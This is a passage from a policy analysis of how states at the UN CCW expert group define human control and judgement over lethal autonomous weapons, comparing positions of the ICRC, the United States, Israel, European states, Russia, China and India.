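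Norway gave the fullest account of why control has to be human. It said that people should keep a central role in the use of force, and that they must interpret the law, apply it to the facts, and be able to apply the result to the weapon so that its effects stay in line with their intentions. Norway agreed that people can contribute to control at different stages of the life cycle, and that a determination before activation is sometimes enough. But it said the duty of constant care can require a new assessment when circumstances change, so it wanted Ireland's text to mention reassessment.

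Germany liked most of the Irish wording but feared that "throughout the operation" implied constant oversight. Finland noted that every weapon has a point of no return, and Singapore objected that nobody could intervene meaningfully in an air-defence engagement lasting seconds. Norway replied that the wording means only that if the law requires a person to make a judgement at a certain moment, that person must be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment.

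That answers the air-defence case fairly well, since no one can reasonably make a fresh judgement in two seconds. It is less clear how it applies to a munition that circles for hours and sends nothing back. If its users never learn that civilians have arrived, they may never make a new judgement, and so never need the capacity to apply one. A state could then meet the requirement by keeping its commanders ignorant. Ireland's insistence on capacity for the whole operation guards against this better, but it brings the ambiguity that worried Germany.

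Ireland also said that existing practice already meets its standard. That's doubtful for the anti-tank shells, which have no abort function. Ireland could answer that the shells search such a small area for such a short time that the commander's judgement doesn't have time to become outdated. If so, "capacity" sometimes means only the ability to choose tight limits before firing, and the two sides then disagree about how tight those limits must be.

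Nigeria wanted to keep indirect control from becoming nominal. Its delegate asked for language requiring control to be effective and sufficient for informed human judgement. The delegate also asked for the return of a limit on the number of engagements, which the chair had removed from his latest proposal. Norway supported the limit because a person would have to reauthorise the weapon after a set number of strikes. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, doubted that a system able to carry out unlimited engagements could be lawful or acceptable. Czechia objected that a weapon facing many incoming threats may have to fire many times very quickly, and that legality can't be judged well from the number of engagements alone. This is true, but the limit doesn't have to be low. A crew could set it at dozens for a gun defending a ship and at one for a munition over a town.

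Stop Killer Robots also made a useful correction to talk of an "appropriate level" of control. In its view, the level should always be sufficient, and only the measures needed to reach it should vary. A time limit and a narrow target profile might be enough over empty sea, but users might also need a live link over a town.

States disagreed even about the order of the words. Pakistan and Egypt preferred "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement" because judgement makes clear what the control is for. Pakistan also feared that a bare reference to control might suggest that a machine could control itself. Türkiye's closing statement in the United Nations transcript suggests that the text adopted three days later kept "control and human judgement".

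Austria, Ireland, Norway and Pakistan were among the 39 states behind Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). Nigeria and others joined that November, bringing the group to 46 states that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?*. The group also included Germany and Finland, so its size shows willingness to negotiate more than support for strict control over each attack.

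### Dignity and human agency

One reason for people to judge each attack, even if machines eventually make fewer mistakes than soldiers, is that machines make different mistakes. Researchers have tricked image-recognition software into classifying a school bus as an ostrich and a turtle as a rifle, errors that almost any person would catch. A machine could make fewer mistakes on average and still cause disasters that a human check would have prevented, if the person checking had enough time and information.

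Better technology could weaken that argument, but it would not resolve the ethical objection. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" (Al-Monitor, 2026). In a joint appeal that Human Rights Watch (2026) published before the November conference, the director of Stop Killer Robots warned that autonomous weapons could change warfare in ways that undermine human dignity.

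The philosopher Robert Sparrow develops this idea further, drawing on Thomas Nagel's work on the morality of war. On this view, an enemy soldier is still a person, and anyone who decides to kill him must acknowledge that. Sparrow argues that when an autonomous weapon launches an attack, in an important sense nobody decides whether this particular person should live or die. He finds the absence of a human intention deeply disrespectful, even if the soldier is a lawful target whom a human gunner would have killed anyway.

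Susanne Burri, another philosopher, replies that a lion hunting its prey isn't being inconsiderate, and neither is a robot following its algorithms. That is fair to the robot, but a robot, unlike a lion, is deployed by people. The complaint is better aimed at the people who arranged for a machine to kill someone whom none of them had considered.

However, if killing without considering the individual is always wrong, then much of modern warfare is wrong, with or without autonomous weapons. An artillery crew firing at coordinates twenty kilometres away knows nothing about the individuals there, and a bomber crew may know no more. Yet few people think that these weapons violate human dignity in a way that rifles do not.

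A defender can answer that dignity requires a person to intend the attack but not to know the victim. An artillery officer has decided to attack the people in a particular position at a particular time, and has to answer for that decision. Someone who releases a weapon over a town for a day, with a target profile that fits armed men, has decided only that it may kill anyone who matches the profile.

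This reply preserves the dignity argument but makes it a matter of degree. If a commander has watched an enemy trench all morning and activates a weapon over it for two minutes, her decision is very similar to the artillery officer's, even though the machine picks the individual soldier. The argument then supports tight limits on place and time more clearly than it supports a complete ban.

It also fits awkwardly with the ICRC's distinction between targeting objects and targeting people. A weapon that matches the shape of a tank kills the crew just as impersonally as one that matches the shape of a human body kills an infantryman, yet the ICRC would permit the first attack under restrictions and ban the second. The ICRC's legal reasons explain the difference better. A tank is a military objective by nature, but a human figure on a sensor may be a soldier fighting, a soldier trying to surrender,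 or a farmer carrying a spade.

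## The view that human judgement can be exercised mostly before use

The United States, Israel, Türkiye and Singapore agree with the ICRC that people must answer for the force an autonomous weapon uses, but disagree with it about when people must exercise judgement. The four states hold that a state can exercise most of the necessary judgement before launch if it designs the weapon carefully, tests it, trains its crews and sets limits for the mission.

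### Carrying out the commander's intent

The fullest statement of this case is the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the expert group. It starts from the premise that if commanders and operators intend a lawful attack, a weapon that does exactly what they want will help them carry one out. The main danger is therefore an "unintended engagement", in which the weapon hits people or objects its operators didn't mean to attack, or causes more collateral damage than the law and the commander's intent allow. The degree of manual control matters only as far as it affects that risk.

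The US paper separates judgement from control with the example of an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but exercises almost no judgement, because he presses the approval button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike. Roff and Moyes made nearly the same complaint about a "fire" button, but they concluded that the operator needs better information and a real chance to intervene, while the United States concluded that control is the wrong thing to measure.

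Manual control can also make force less accurate. Phalanx, the ship-based Aegis system and the Patriot air-defence system strike incoming missiles far faster and more accurately than a gunner could by hand. Hellfire and Javelin missiles home in on targets that an operator has identified. The HARM missile, which attacks radars, and the SMArt 155 artillery shell go further, sensing the categories of target they are programmed to detect and guiding themselves in. The United States believes that all these weapons carry out their users' intentions better than weapons without sensors would, and that none of them takes a decision away from people.

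The paper's example from outside targeting is a US Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns it to the pilot once the danger has passed. The pilot briefly loses control, but the system does what the pilot wants. This illustrates the principle well, but it is an easy case because the system's designers can safely assume that pilots don't want to crash. Designers of a munition can't be as sure what its commander would want if a bus stopped beside the target.

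The United States argues that the machine needn't make legal assessments, because people can arrange the attack so that a simple machine is good enough. They might confine a weapon to an enemy headquarters complex. The whole complex is a military objective, so using the weapon there is much like shelling it. Or they might have the weapon look for a signature that civilian objects generally lack, such as the emissions of a military radar. Both methods help with distinction but do less for proportionality, since neither the boundary nor the signature shows how many civilians are nearby. People have to estimate that separately, and the estimate can go out of date.

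The United States also argues that if a new weapon protects civilians better than the old ones, using it is likely to be more ethical than refraining. On this reasoning, a rule that required slower or less accurate human control would lead to more deaths.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon had put this approach into policy before the expert group existed. It issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with a new version, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Michael Horowitz, the official who briefed reporters on the new version, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense.

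The directive's central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States told the expert group that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. It added that the Pentagon had knowingly chosen to permit weapons whose programming makes "decisions" related to targeting.

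A standard this loose depends heavily on who applies it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes two senior reviews. Before formal development, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon. Before fielding, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent.

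Officials must also check how the weapon performs in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to interfere with it, and testers should look for unexpected behaviour in complex surroundings. The assessment should be more demanding when a failure would have more serious consequences. Crews must learn the weapon's limits, a requirement the United States links to past accidents in which Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. The interface must be understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If machine learning later changes how the weapon operates, the weapon must be tested again.

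The U.S. Department of Defense exempts several kinds of weapon from the senior reviews. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt. So are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they engage objects such as missiles and not people. The 2023 version of the directive extends this exemption to the defence of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as jammers, are also exempt, and the directive doesn't cover mines. Phalanx would fit the exemption for local defence. The imaginary radar-attacking munition would not, so senior officials would have to review its design before the engineers had finished it, when adding a radio would still be fairly cheap.

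The directive has two other large gaps. Horowitz told reporters that it doesn't prohibit any particular weapon or cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work and early field experiments.

Directive 3000.09 is also due for revision. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. On 24 October, Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* still treated the directive as current policy. In November, Rabechault and Zamora's news agency report *'A moral red line'?* used the old wording for the US position, "appropriate levels of human judgement".

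The revision could change a lot without altering those words. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what would offset the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. In April the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a separate targeting doctrine that describes a future move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting, also quotes a Pentagon official as saying that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That standard is stricter than the directive, which allows weapons to select and engage targets once someone has activated them.

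### Israel, Türkiye and Singapore

Israel gave the clearest account of when people can exercise judgement. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate told the expert group on 1 September 2026 that people might do so through system design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon, without supervising it at every stage. In the radar example, an engineer sets the matching threshold, the commander picks two radar types, a rectangular area and a 90-minute period, and the crew decides to launch. Each of these choices narrows what the munition may attack, and Israel's position implies that together they can provide enough human judgement.

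Israel and Pakistan both disliked the chair's phrase "provided they determine", for opposite reasons. Pakistan feared that a single determination before launch would be enough to satisfy it. Israel feared that it would require a human determination for each specific use. In its view, IHL does not require this, and such a requirement is hard to reconcile with indirect control. Israel proposed that people exercise control directly or indirectly "provided that the use of LAWS will comply with applicable IHL". This wording still requires the use to be lawful, but it no longer mentions a person determining that.

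Israel wanted a similar revision to the measure under which only a person may authorise substantial changes to a mission's parameters. It preferred to rule out changes that would violate IHL, arguing that a system may lawfully update itself within preset legal and technical limits without anyone involved in real time. Setting those limits would be difficult, because the people who set them have to foresee which changes would be unlawful in places they haven't seen.

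Türkiye accepted the group's text but gave its own interpretation in a statement on 4 September. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and don't require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that a weapon may perform autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person authorised earlier.

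Türkiye added that "must" in the text binds each state only as far as its existing obligations go, and noted that it has not joined Additional Protocol I. The United States and Israel have not joined it either. Their absence weakens one argument for human judgement in each attack, which Roff and Moyes drew from the wording of Article 57 of that Protocol. Many lawyers regard the core of that article as customary law that binds every state, but Türkiye said that accepting the group's formulations did not mean acknowledging them as settled custom.

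Singapore's delegate described an autonomous weapon defending against threats that arrive within seconds, and said a person probably couldn't think fast enough to intervene meaningfully. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers the last three kilometres to a ship in ten seconds. In that time, a sailor supervising the ship's automatic gun would have to notice the alert, identify the object, decide whether to stop the gun and press the button. If he stopped it wrongly, the missile would hit the ship. His useful decisions come earlier, when he switches the gun to automatic, chooses the sector it covers and checks for friendly aircraft.

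Singapore concluded that a capacity to act on human judgement "throughout the operation" would be impossible to put into practice and would contradict the notion of autonomy. It also asked the group to keep the word "anticipated" before "effects", because the law judges attackers by what they could expect and doesn't require perfect prediction.

Singapore's example is convincing for air defence. The gun fires at fast objects heading for the ship, few of which could be civilian, and the crew can see much of what is around them. The example shows that constant intervention shouldn't be required for all weapons, but it doesn't show that advance judgement is enough for a munition that circles for hours.

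### Control as a means and not a rule

These positions rest on the claim that IHL does not prescribe methods. Some of its rules prescribe a result, such as the ban on directing attacks at civilians, and others set a standard of conduct, such as the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The law doesn't specify whether an artillery officer should find the enemy with a map, a forward observer or a computer, and on this view it doesn't specify how much of the work she should leave to the munition either. The United States wrote in 2018 that control can be a useful means of applying the law but "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". Israel said in September that concepts such as judgement and control are not a standalone rule of IHL, only possible ways of supporting compliance.

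This is hard to fault as a reading of the treaties. Even Denmark, which found Ireland's stricter wording promising, told the group that IHL contains no explicit rule on human judgement and control. But it added that complying with the existing rules always requires some form of human involvement when a state uses an autonomous weapon.

The United States also has a practical reason to resist a fixed standard, because technology may make it outdated. A design that would be indiscriminate today might later spare more civilians than the alternatives. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that US representatives took the same position that March, again declining to accept fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations. The prospect of technological change is a good reason not to write a maximum search area or a required type of radio link into a treaty.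 It has less force against the ICRC's requirement that users be able to foresee and limit a weapon's effects, because that requirement would make as much sense for future weapons.

The claim is weaker for proportionality, because that rule depends on what somebody expected and weighed before the attack, not on its results. A commander may act lawfully even if the attack kills civilians whom nobody could have expected to be there, and may act unlawfully if a reckless attack happens to harm no one. Israel's outcome-only wording therefore leaves out part of what compliance involves. Israel could answer that planners form their expectations when they set the limits of a mission. But they would then need to know something about that mission, and a general view that the weapon is reliable would not be enough.

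The United States seems to accept this. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate told the group that the rules on attack always require a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and measures that limit civilian harm. How thorough the assessment must be depends on what is feasible, including the time available, but someone has to make one. On this point the United States is closer to Norway than to Israel.

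### Whether a general approval is enough

Critics worry that officials will approve a weapon in general and treat that approval as a judgement about every attack it makes. Bangladesh told the group that human involvement must not become "merely remote or procedural", and that the law requires more than a general legal assessment. Sri Lanka warned that militaries could cite the operational context whenever they wanted to lower the level of control. Belgium gave the hypothetical example of a weapon that proposes a change to its own mission and an employee of the manufacturer who approves the change. This would meet the draft's requirement for human authorisation, even though the employee had no part in the operation.

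The four governments can reply that a mission plan is much narrower than a general approval, and that US policy already allows for approvals to expire. The United States gave the example of a ceasefire agreed after a commander has authorised an attack. Striking the authorised target could then count as an unintended engagement. Directive 3000.09 therefore requires designers to make a weapon finish its engagements within the period its users intended, or else stop or ask for further human input.

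In September 2026 the United States went somewhat further. Its delegate acknowledged Ireland's concern about the time that may pass between judgement and effect. He proposed that, where the law makes it necessary and "to the extent feasible", people monitor the weapon after launch and suspend, cancel or redirect its attack. He also thought it too weak to say that people "can" limit a weapon's effects, because the rules on attack require them to do so where necessary. But he objected to requiring deactivation "in a timely manner", and suggested that people deactivate a weapon, where feasible, once it no longer serves the military purpose they activated it for.

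The American proposal doesn't say whether "feasible" covers only what the crew can do with the weapon they have, or also what the state could reasonably have built. If the two sides in the radar example agreed a ceasefire at 06:30, the munition would keep searching until its 90 minutes were up, because it has no radio to receive new instructions. Under the first reading, cancelling the attack isn't feasible and the crew has broken no rule. Under the second, someone has to justify leaving out the radio. The directive is closer to the second reading because it requires senior officials to examine a design before formal development, but it is national policy, and the president was able to order a rewrite within 90 days.

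Anyone who relies on judgement before use must also show that the advance work gets done. An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is only partly reassuring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO's survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the department's principles for responsible AI. But four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with those principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

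The survey doesn't show that the senior reviews fail, because the principles come from a memo and are looser than Directive 3000.09, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Outsiders have few ways to find out whether the reviews fail. Pentagon officials have repeatedly declined to say which weapons have gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

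## Middle positions, and those of Russia, China and India

The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and much of Europe treat control as something a whole military exercises through its rules, training, orders, software and crews. In their view, looking only at the operator during an attack misses most of what restrains the weapon. They differ widely on which measures to require at each stage. Norway asks for almost as much as Ireland does, while Australia wouldn't make any particular measure compulsory in all circumstances.

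Russia, China and India also endorse human involvement. Russia would let each government decide what form that involvement takes, while China and India reserve their firmest demands for a small class of weapons.

### The United Kingdom, Canada and Australia

On 1 September 2026 Portugal told the expert group that control has to be human. According to the United Nations transcript, the British delegate replied that human mechanisms are "only one facet" of the controls that may be needed to comply with IHL. She added that focusing too narrowly on responsibility at one point in the life cycle could miss an important category of governance.

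For the radar-attacking munition, for example, software could keep it inside the commander's rectangle, a certification rule could keep it ten kilometres from civilian ports, and a contract could specify who may edit its library of radars. Each measure would limit what the munition can strike, even though nobody is steering it.

The UK describes a sequence in which the law sets the requirements, a person bound by the law judges the anticipated effects, and "measures of control" put that judgement into practice. The measures may apply to the weapon itself or to how and where people use it. The UK doesn't want them to replace human judgement. Japan supported writing this link between judgement and the measures into the text, and France found the idea promising.

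Because the UK bases the judgement on Article 57, which covers expected harm and anticipated military advantage, at least part of the judgement must concern a particular attack. This partly answers the complaint that British policy puts too much weight on early research. But in this debate the UK didn't say that anyone must be able to act on new information after launch, so a sufficiently careful plan for the radar munition might satisfy the British position.

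Canada gives more attention to the person who chooses the measures. Its delegate said that people use judgement to work out what must be done for an attack's anticipated effects to comply with IHL. That judgement determines how much control is necessary and of what kind. The control may be direct or indirect, and people may exercise it before or during the attack. In an empty desert, a commander might decide that a boundary and a timer are enough. Near a village, she might decide that she needs a live link, and if the munition has none, she should attack in some other way.

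Canada would accept the new word order, "control and human judgement", only if the text kept its second sentence, which is about people determining that the use will comply. In Canada's view, this determination secures a person's role in deciding how much control an attack needs. Israel wanted the determination removed, and Pakistan feared that states would treat it as a substitute for control. Canada also said that the measures listed in the text are not existing obligations and are not cumulative, so a state needn't apply all of them each time.

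Australia developed the idea of a "system of control" in a 2019 paper for the expert group. According to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), the paper sets out control measures and assurance processes for any military use of force, then shows how they could apply to autonomous weapons from design to retirement. Australia claims that many control points together provide enough human oversight for a weapon to meet legal standards once deployed.

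That is plausible if different control points catch different mistakes. In the radar example they didn't, because nobody at any stage before launch was responsible for checking whether the crew could call off an attack. Another control point would have helped only if someone there had checked this, so the number of control points is a poor measure of how good the system is.

In September 2026 Australia said that control and human judgement are a means of complying with IHL, not a separate legal obligation. It said it couldn't support wording that required the listed measures in every case, because the measures a state needs depend on the circumstances.

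Czechia reasons similarly but sets a limit. According to the United Nations record of that morning, its delegate said that people may exercise judgement during legal review, testing and preparation, and needn't do so immediately before each engagement. The delegate added that "indirect" control must not mean handing the legal judgement to another autonomous system. Software may classify an object as a tank, but a person has to decide under what conditions the weapon may attack tanks and whether to use it in a particular operation.

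### The European working paper and its sponsors

Eleven European states submitted a joint working paper on the "human element" in 2025: Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, lists the paper in its *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). The sponsors' separate national statements in September 2026 show where they agree and where they differ.

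France stated the common ground most clearly when it said that a commander must reasonably anticipate a weapon's effects, direct them against a specific military objective and limit incidental harm. How the commander controls the weapon depends on the system, its mission and where it operates. Control can be direct or fairly indirect, and people can exercise it throughout the life cycle, particularly in development or deployment. Bulgaria said that IHL doesn't technically demand human control at every stage but does require control over effects. Sweden accepted that people can exercise control through technical systems.

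The sponsors disagreed over the more specific measures. Norway wanted to keep the limit on the number of engagements, but Germany, Denmark, Italy and Spain were content to drop it. Italy doubted that the limit would be an effective control and feared that it would lead to more weapons, presumably because a force could get around a limit on each weapon by buying more of them.

Italy and Germany were stricter about weapons that change their own mission. Italy wanted to restrict systems that keep learning after activation and might alter the parameters a person had entered. Germany thought a person should authorise any substantial change a weapon makes to its targets or mission, whenever the change occurs.

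Finland offered an unusual answer to the problem of autonomous weapons that users can no longer stop. Its delegate said the onboard software could still break off the attack. This is attractive for the radar munition, whose software might recognise a row of parked cars on camera and divert the dive. But it would work only in circumstances that engineers had foreseen and the camera could detect, and it counts the weapon's ability to stop itself as part of control. Peru told the group that it couldn't accept any wording which suggested that the system, and not people, might exercise control.

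### Whether "it depends on context" excuses anything

All these states say that the necessary control depends on context. The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" expresses the same idea. Australia and the UK supported it in the 2025 consultations, but so did Austria, Ireland and the ICRC, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The phrase can't require much by itself if states with positions as different as Australia's and Austria's both support it.

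Sri Lanka reasonably feared that militaries would cite the context whenever they wanted less control, so it wanted the core elements of control to be mandatory minimums. Egypt's delegate went further, saying that listing measures without specifying who must carry them out leaves states free to treat them as aspirations. He also warned that a weapon might count as compliant because it has technical controls, while human judgement becomes an afterthought.

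The engineers of the radar munition left out the radio, and they could argue that the context justified this because they expected jamming. If that argument is acceptable, it is hard to think of a design choice that context couldn't justify.

A good reply is that context should raise the demand as often as it lowers it, and that a specific person has to assess that context. The Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, speaking also for Utrecht University, proposed wording that would place this duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", the people whom Article 57 already addresses, and require them to be able to anticipate the weapon's effects in the circumstances at the time. The engineers' forecast about jamming would then matter very little. The commander would have to work out what the munition might do that morning in a rectangle containing three villages, and if she couldn't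 tell, she couldn't lawfully launch it there.

States recognised that the choice of contextual factors affects how much human control is required. Austria proposed naming the presence of civilians, which would tend to increase the control required. Israel proposed adding "measures implemented prior to use", which would allow steps taken earlier to reduce it. The United States suggested human capabilities and limitations, which could raise or lower it, since operator fatigue is a reason both for more automatic safeguards and for fewer simultaneous missions.

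Under the middle positions, as under most of IHL, the state still judges its own compliance, even with a named decision-maker and a good list of factors. A fixed maximum duration would at least let an outsider check whether a commander had kept to it, which isn't possible when the limit is "what the context requires".

### Russia

Russia endorses human control but objects to almost every attempt to specify it. At a meeting in September 2026 to prepare the CCW's review conference, its delegate said that human control over the functioning of autonomous weapons is important for ensuring compliance with IHL, and that states should decide the "specific forms and methods" of that control. He saw no convincing argument for new preventive restrictions or prohibitions. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he also said the weapons could significantly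 reduce the harm that IHL exists to limit.

The case for letting states choose their own methods is fairly strong and not unique to Russia. Armed forces differ in equipment, doctrine and training, and existing law rarely prescribes how they organise decisions. A state that breaks the rules on distinction or proportionality is responsible whatever method it used.

On 1 September, according to the United Nations transcript, Russia asked the group to delete the chair's clause on determining compliance from an attack's anticipated effects, and to say only that people exercise control directly or indirectly in accordance with IHL. It argued that IHL doesn't make such forecasts a binding element of human control, and that people might later misinterpret them. Its delegate asked who would decide whether someone had forecast the consequences fully and correctly.

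The question is fair, but it already arises under IHL for other weapons. Applying the proportionality rule in Additional Protocol I, which Russia has joined, requires forecasting an attack's effects. Ukraine's delegate told the group the same afternoon that international criminal law uses this idea too, in the "reasonable military commander" standard developed by the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A court using that standard asks what a reasonable commander would have expected with the information available, so an honest forecast that turns out to be wrong is not necessarily a crime.

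The United States also wants to let states choose their own methods, but it says an assessment of anticipated effects is always necessary. Under Russia's wording, a government could say it had exercised control without showing that anyone had estimated what the weapon would do.

Russia accepted without comment the measure under which users can deactivate a weapon in time. The United States, China and India wanted to loosen it. Russia's agreement may mean little, however, because it regards the measures on the list only as possible examples of control. It named no stage at which control has to occur.

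### China

China has a more developed theory of which weapons are unacceptable. In a 2022 working paper for the expert group, it listed five features of such a weapon:

- It carries a payload sufficient to kill.
- It operates without human intervention or control throughout its task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills or injures regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
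- It learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond what people expected.

The paper presents these as characteristics of a single class, so a weapon probably needs all five to belong to it, which makes the class very small. A weapon that hunts for people by itself and kills indiscriminately, but can't learn, would seem to fall outside it. A weapon with a timer that shuts it down after a day might also fall outside, if a timer counts as a way of terminating it. The existing ban on indiscriminate weapons would already cover a weapon that attacks regardless of the target.

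China's requirements for all other weapons therefore matter more. Under the 2022 paper, acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and their use must comply with IHL. The radar munition fits neither class. It falls outside the unacceptable class because it can't learn and it aims at particular objects, and outside the acceptable class because nobody can suspend it after launch.

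China asked for less in its September 2026 comments. According to the United Nations record, its delegate called human control a core element of the text and said that judgement is part of it. China wanted to keep the statement that control needn't be constant. It also proposed moving the deactivation measure to the development stage, where designers would build in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed". Its example was a small weapon that deactivates automatically when it loses its connection. Under this wording, a designer could decide that the radar munition needs only a timer, whereas the 2022 standard would have required a way to stop it.

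The Chinese delegate also found the listed limits on scale, duration and geographical area too restrictive and wanted to keep only the limit on types of targets. He argued that legality depends on satisfying the principles of IHL, and that different battlefields call for different ways of doing so. On that approach, the list would still include the commander's choice of radar types, but not her rectangle or her 90-minute limit, the two measures that did most to reduce the danger to the villages.

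### India

India argues that technology itself is neutral and that regulation should deal only with a weapon system's use and effects. India's *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes human judgement and oversight as essential, in forms and at stages that depend on the operation and the weapon. India holds that ultimate responsibility for a system's use always rests with the human operator or user.

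In the paper, India defines a weapon as fully autonomous only if a person is out of the loop for all three functions of identifying, selecting and engaging a target. India would exclude uncrewed vehicles and weapons already in use that have a person in or on the loop. It would also regulate only weapons designed for use against humans, because it thinks the ethical objection arises mainly from delegating life-and-death decisions to machines.

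These exclusions would remove most of today's autonomous weapons from the framework, since operators supervise nearly all of them except mines. India would presumably exclude the unsupervised radar munition as well, because it was designed to attack radars. India and the ICRC both single out weapons aimed at people, but the ICRC would ban them and restrict the rest, while India would leave the rest outside the framework.

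Within its narrow class of weapons, India supports prohibiting the use of fully autonomous weapons that can't comply with IHL. It wants appropriate regulation of the others, with each state implementing that regulation under its own policies. India treats fail-safe mechanisms, automatic deactivation, testing, certification, and training for operators and commanders as voluntary best practices.

In India's *Statements/Interventions during the First Session of GGE on LAWS* (2025), its delegate explained why India prefers to focus on the use of weapons rather than their design. He said that existing law covers a weapon's whole life cycle, but that imposing IHL obligations on design and development would go beyond the purpose of IHL, stigmatise technology and hamper research. He also asked the group to replace "human control" with "human judgement" throughout. In his view, both terms are subjective,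 and people can exercise control through software, but only by applying human judgement.

India gives the user ultimate responsibility but gives the designer only voluntary advice. In the radar example, the operator had no abort button because of a decision made eleven years earlier. India's delegate acknowledged this connection in September 2026, when he told the group that users may not always be able to deactivate a weapon because that depends on its design. He took this as a reason to make the measure more flexible, but it is at least as good a reason to ask more of designers.

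By then India had accepted the phrase "control and human judgement". It still didn't regard any of the listed measures as necessary in itself, and expected that a state might apply one or two of them.

### The positions compared

States' views on binding rules don't follow neatly from their views on control. In Brazil's statement of September 2025, 39 parties and three observers said they were ready to move towards negotiations on the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). Ten of the eleven sponsors of the European paper joined the statement. The exception was the Netherlands, presumably because a Dutch ambassador chaired the group.

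After the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report, the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* listed China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the UK and the United States as opposed to a treaty or undecided. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026, Türkiye said that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument, which the ICRC (2026) wants.

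In the table, "not stated" means that a government took no clear position in the papers and debates described above.

| State or group | Minimum human involvement | Stage | Binding rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICRC | Users can anticipate, direct and limit the effects | Each attack | Yes |
| European group | Judgement and control, direct or indirect | Across the life cycle; sponsors differ on reassessment after launch | Ten of eleven ready to negotiate; common view on legal form not stated |
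| United Kingdom | Judgement of anticipated effects, carried out through measures of control | Across the life cycle, with judgement tied to the attack | Not stated; wants a new mandate with broad support |
| Canada | A person judges what control is necessary | Before or during an attack | Not stated |
| Australia | Whatever measures IHL compliance needs in the circumstances | Control points from design to retirement | Not stated |
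| United States | Responsible chain of command, assessment of effects, limits on civilian harm | Mostly before use; later intervention where feasible | Not stated; wants more legal and technical work |
| Israel | Judgement and control that may be indirect | Design, planning or activation can suffice | Considers existing IHL sufficient |
| Türkiye | A person authorises the mission's parameters | Before the weapon acts within them | No |
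| Russia | Control in a form the state chooses | Not stated | No new restrictions |
| China | Human judgement and control, not constant | Deactivation functions at development; otherwise not stated | Supports developing rules within the CCW; legal form not stated |
| India | Human judgement and oversight | Varies with context; regulation covers use only | Would prohibit using one narrow class; legal form not stated |

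## What states have agreed about the life cycle, 2018 to 2026

Despite these differences, governments have agreed common wording on the life cycle several times since 2018. It combines two ideas. The first is that people can exercise some of the control that the law requires long before an attack, for instance by testing a weapon or setting its target profile. The second is that states have duties at every stage of the life cycle, including design and development. A government can accept the first idea and still deny that it has any duties at the early stages. Several governments take roughly this view, which explains much of what happened to the expert group's final draft.

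### From the guiding principles to the rolling text

In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, ten of which it had drafted the year before. Under the new principle, human-machine interaction may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, but it should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. Because the wording is "may", a state can count its engineers' work towards the human role, but the principle doesn't specify what the engineers have to do.

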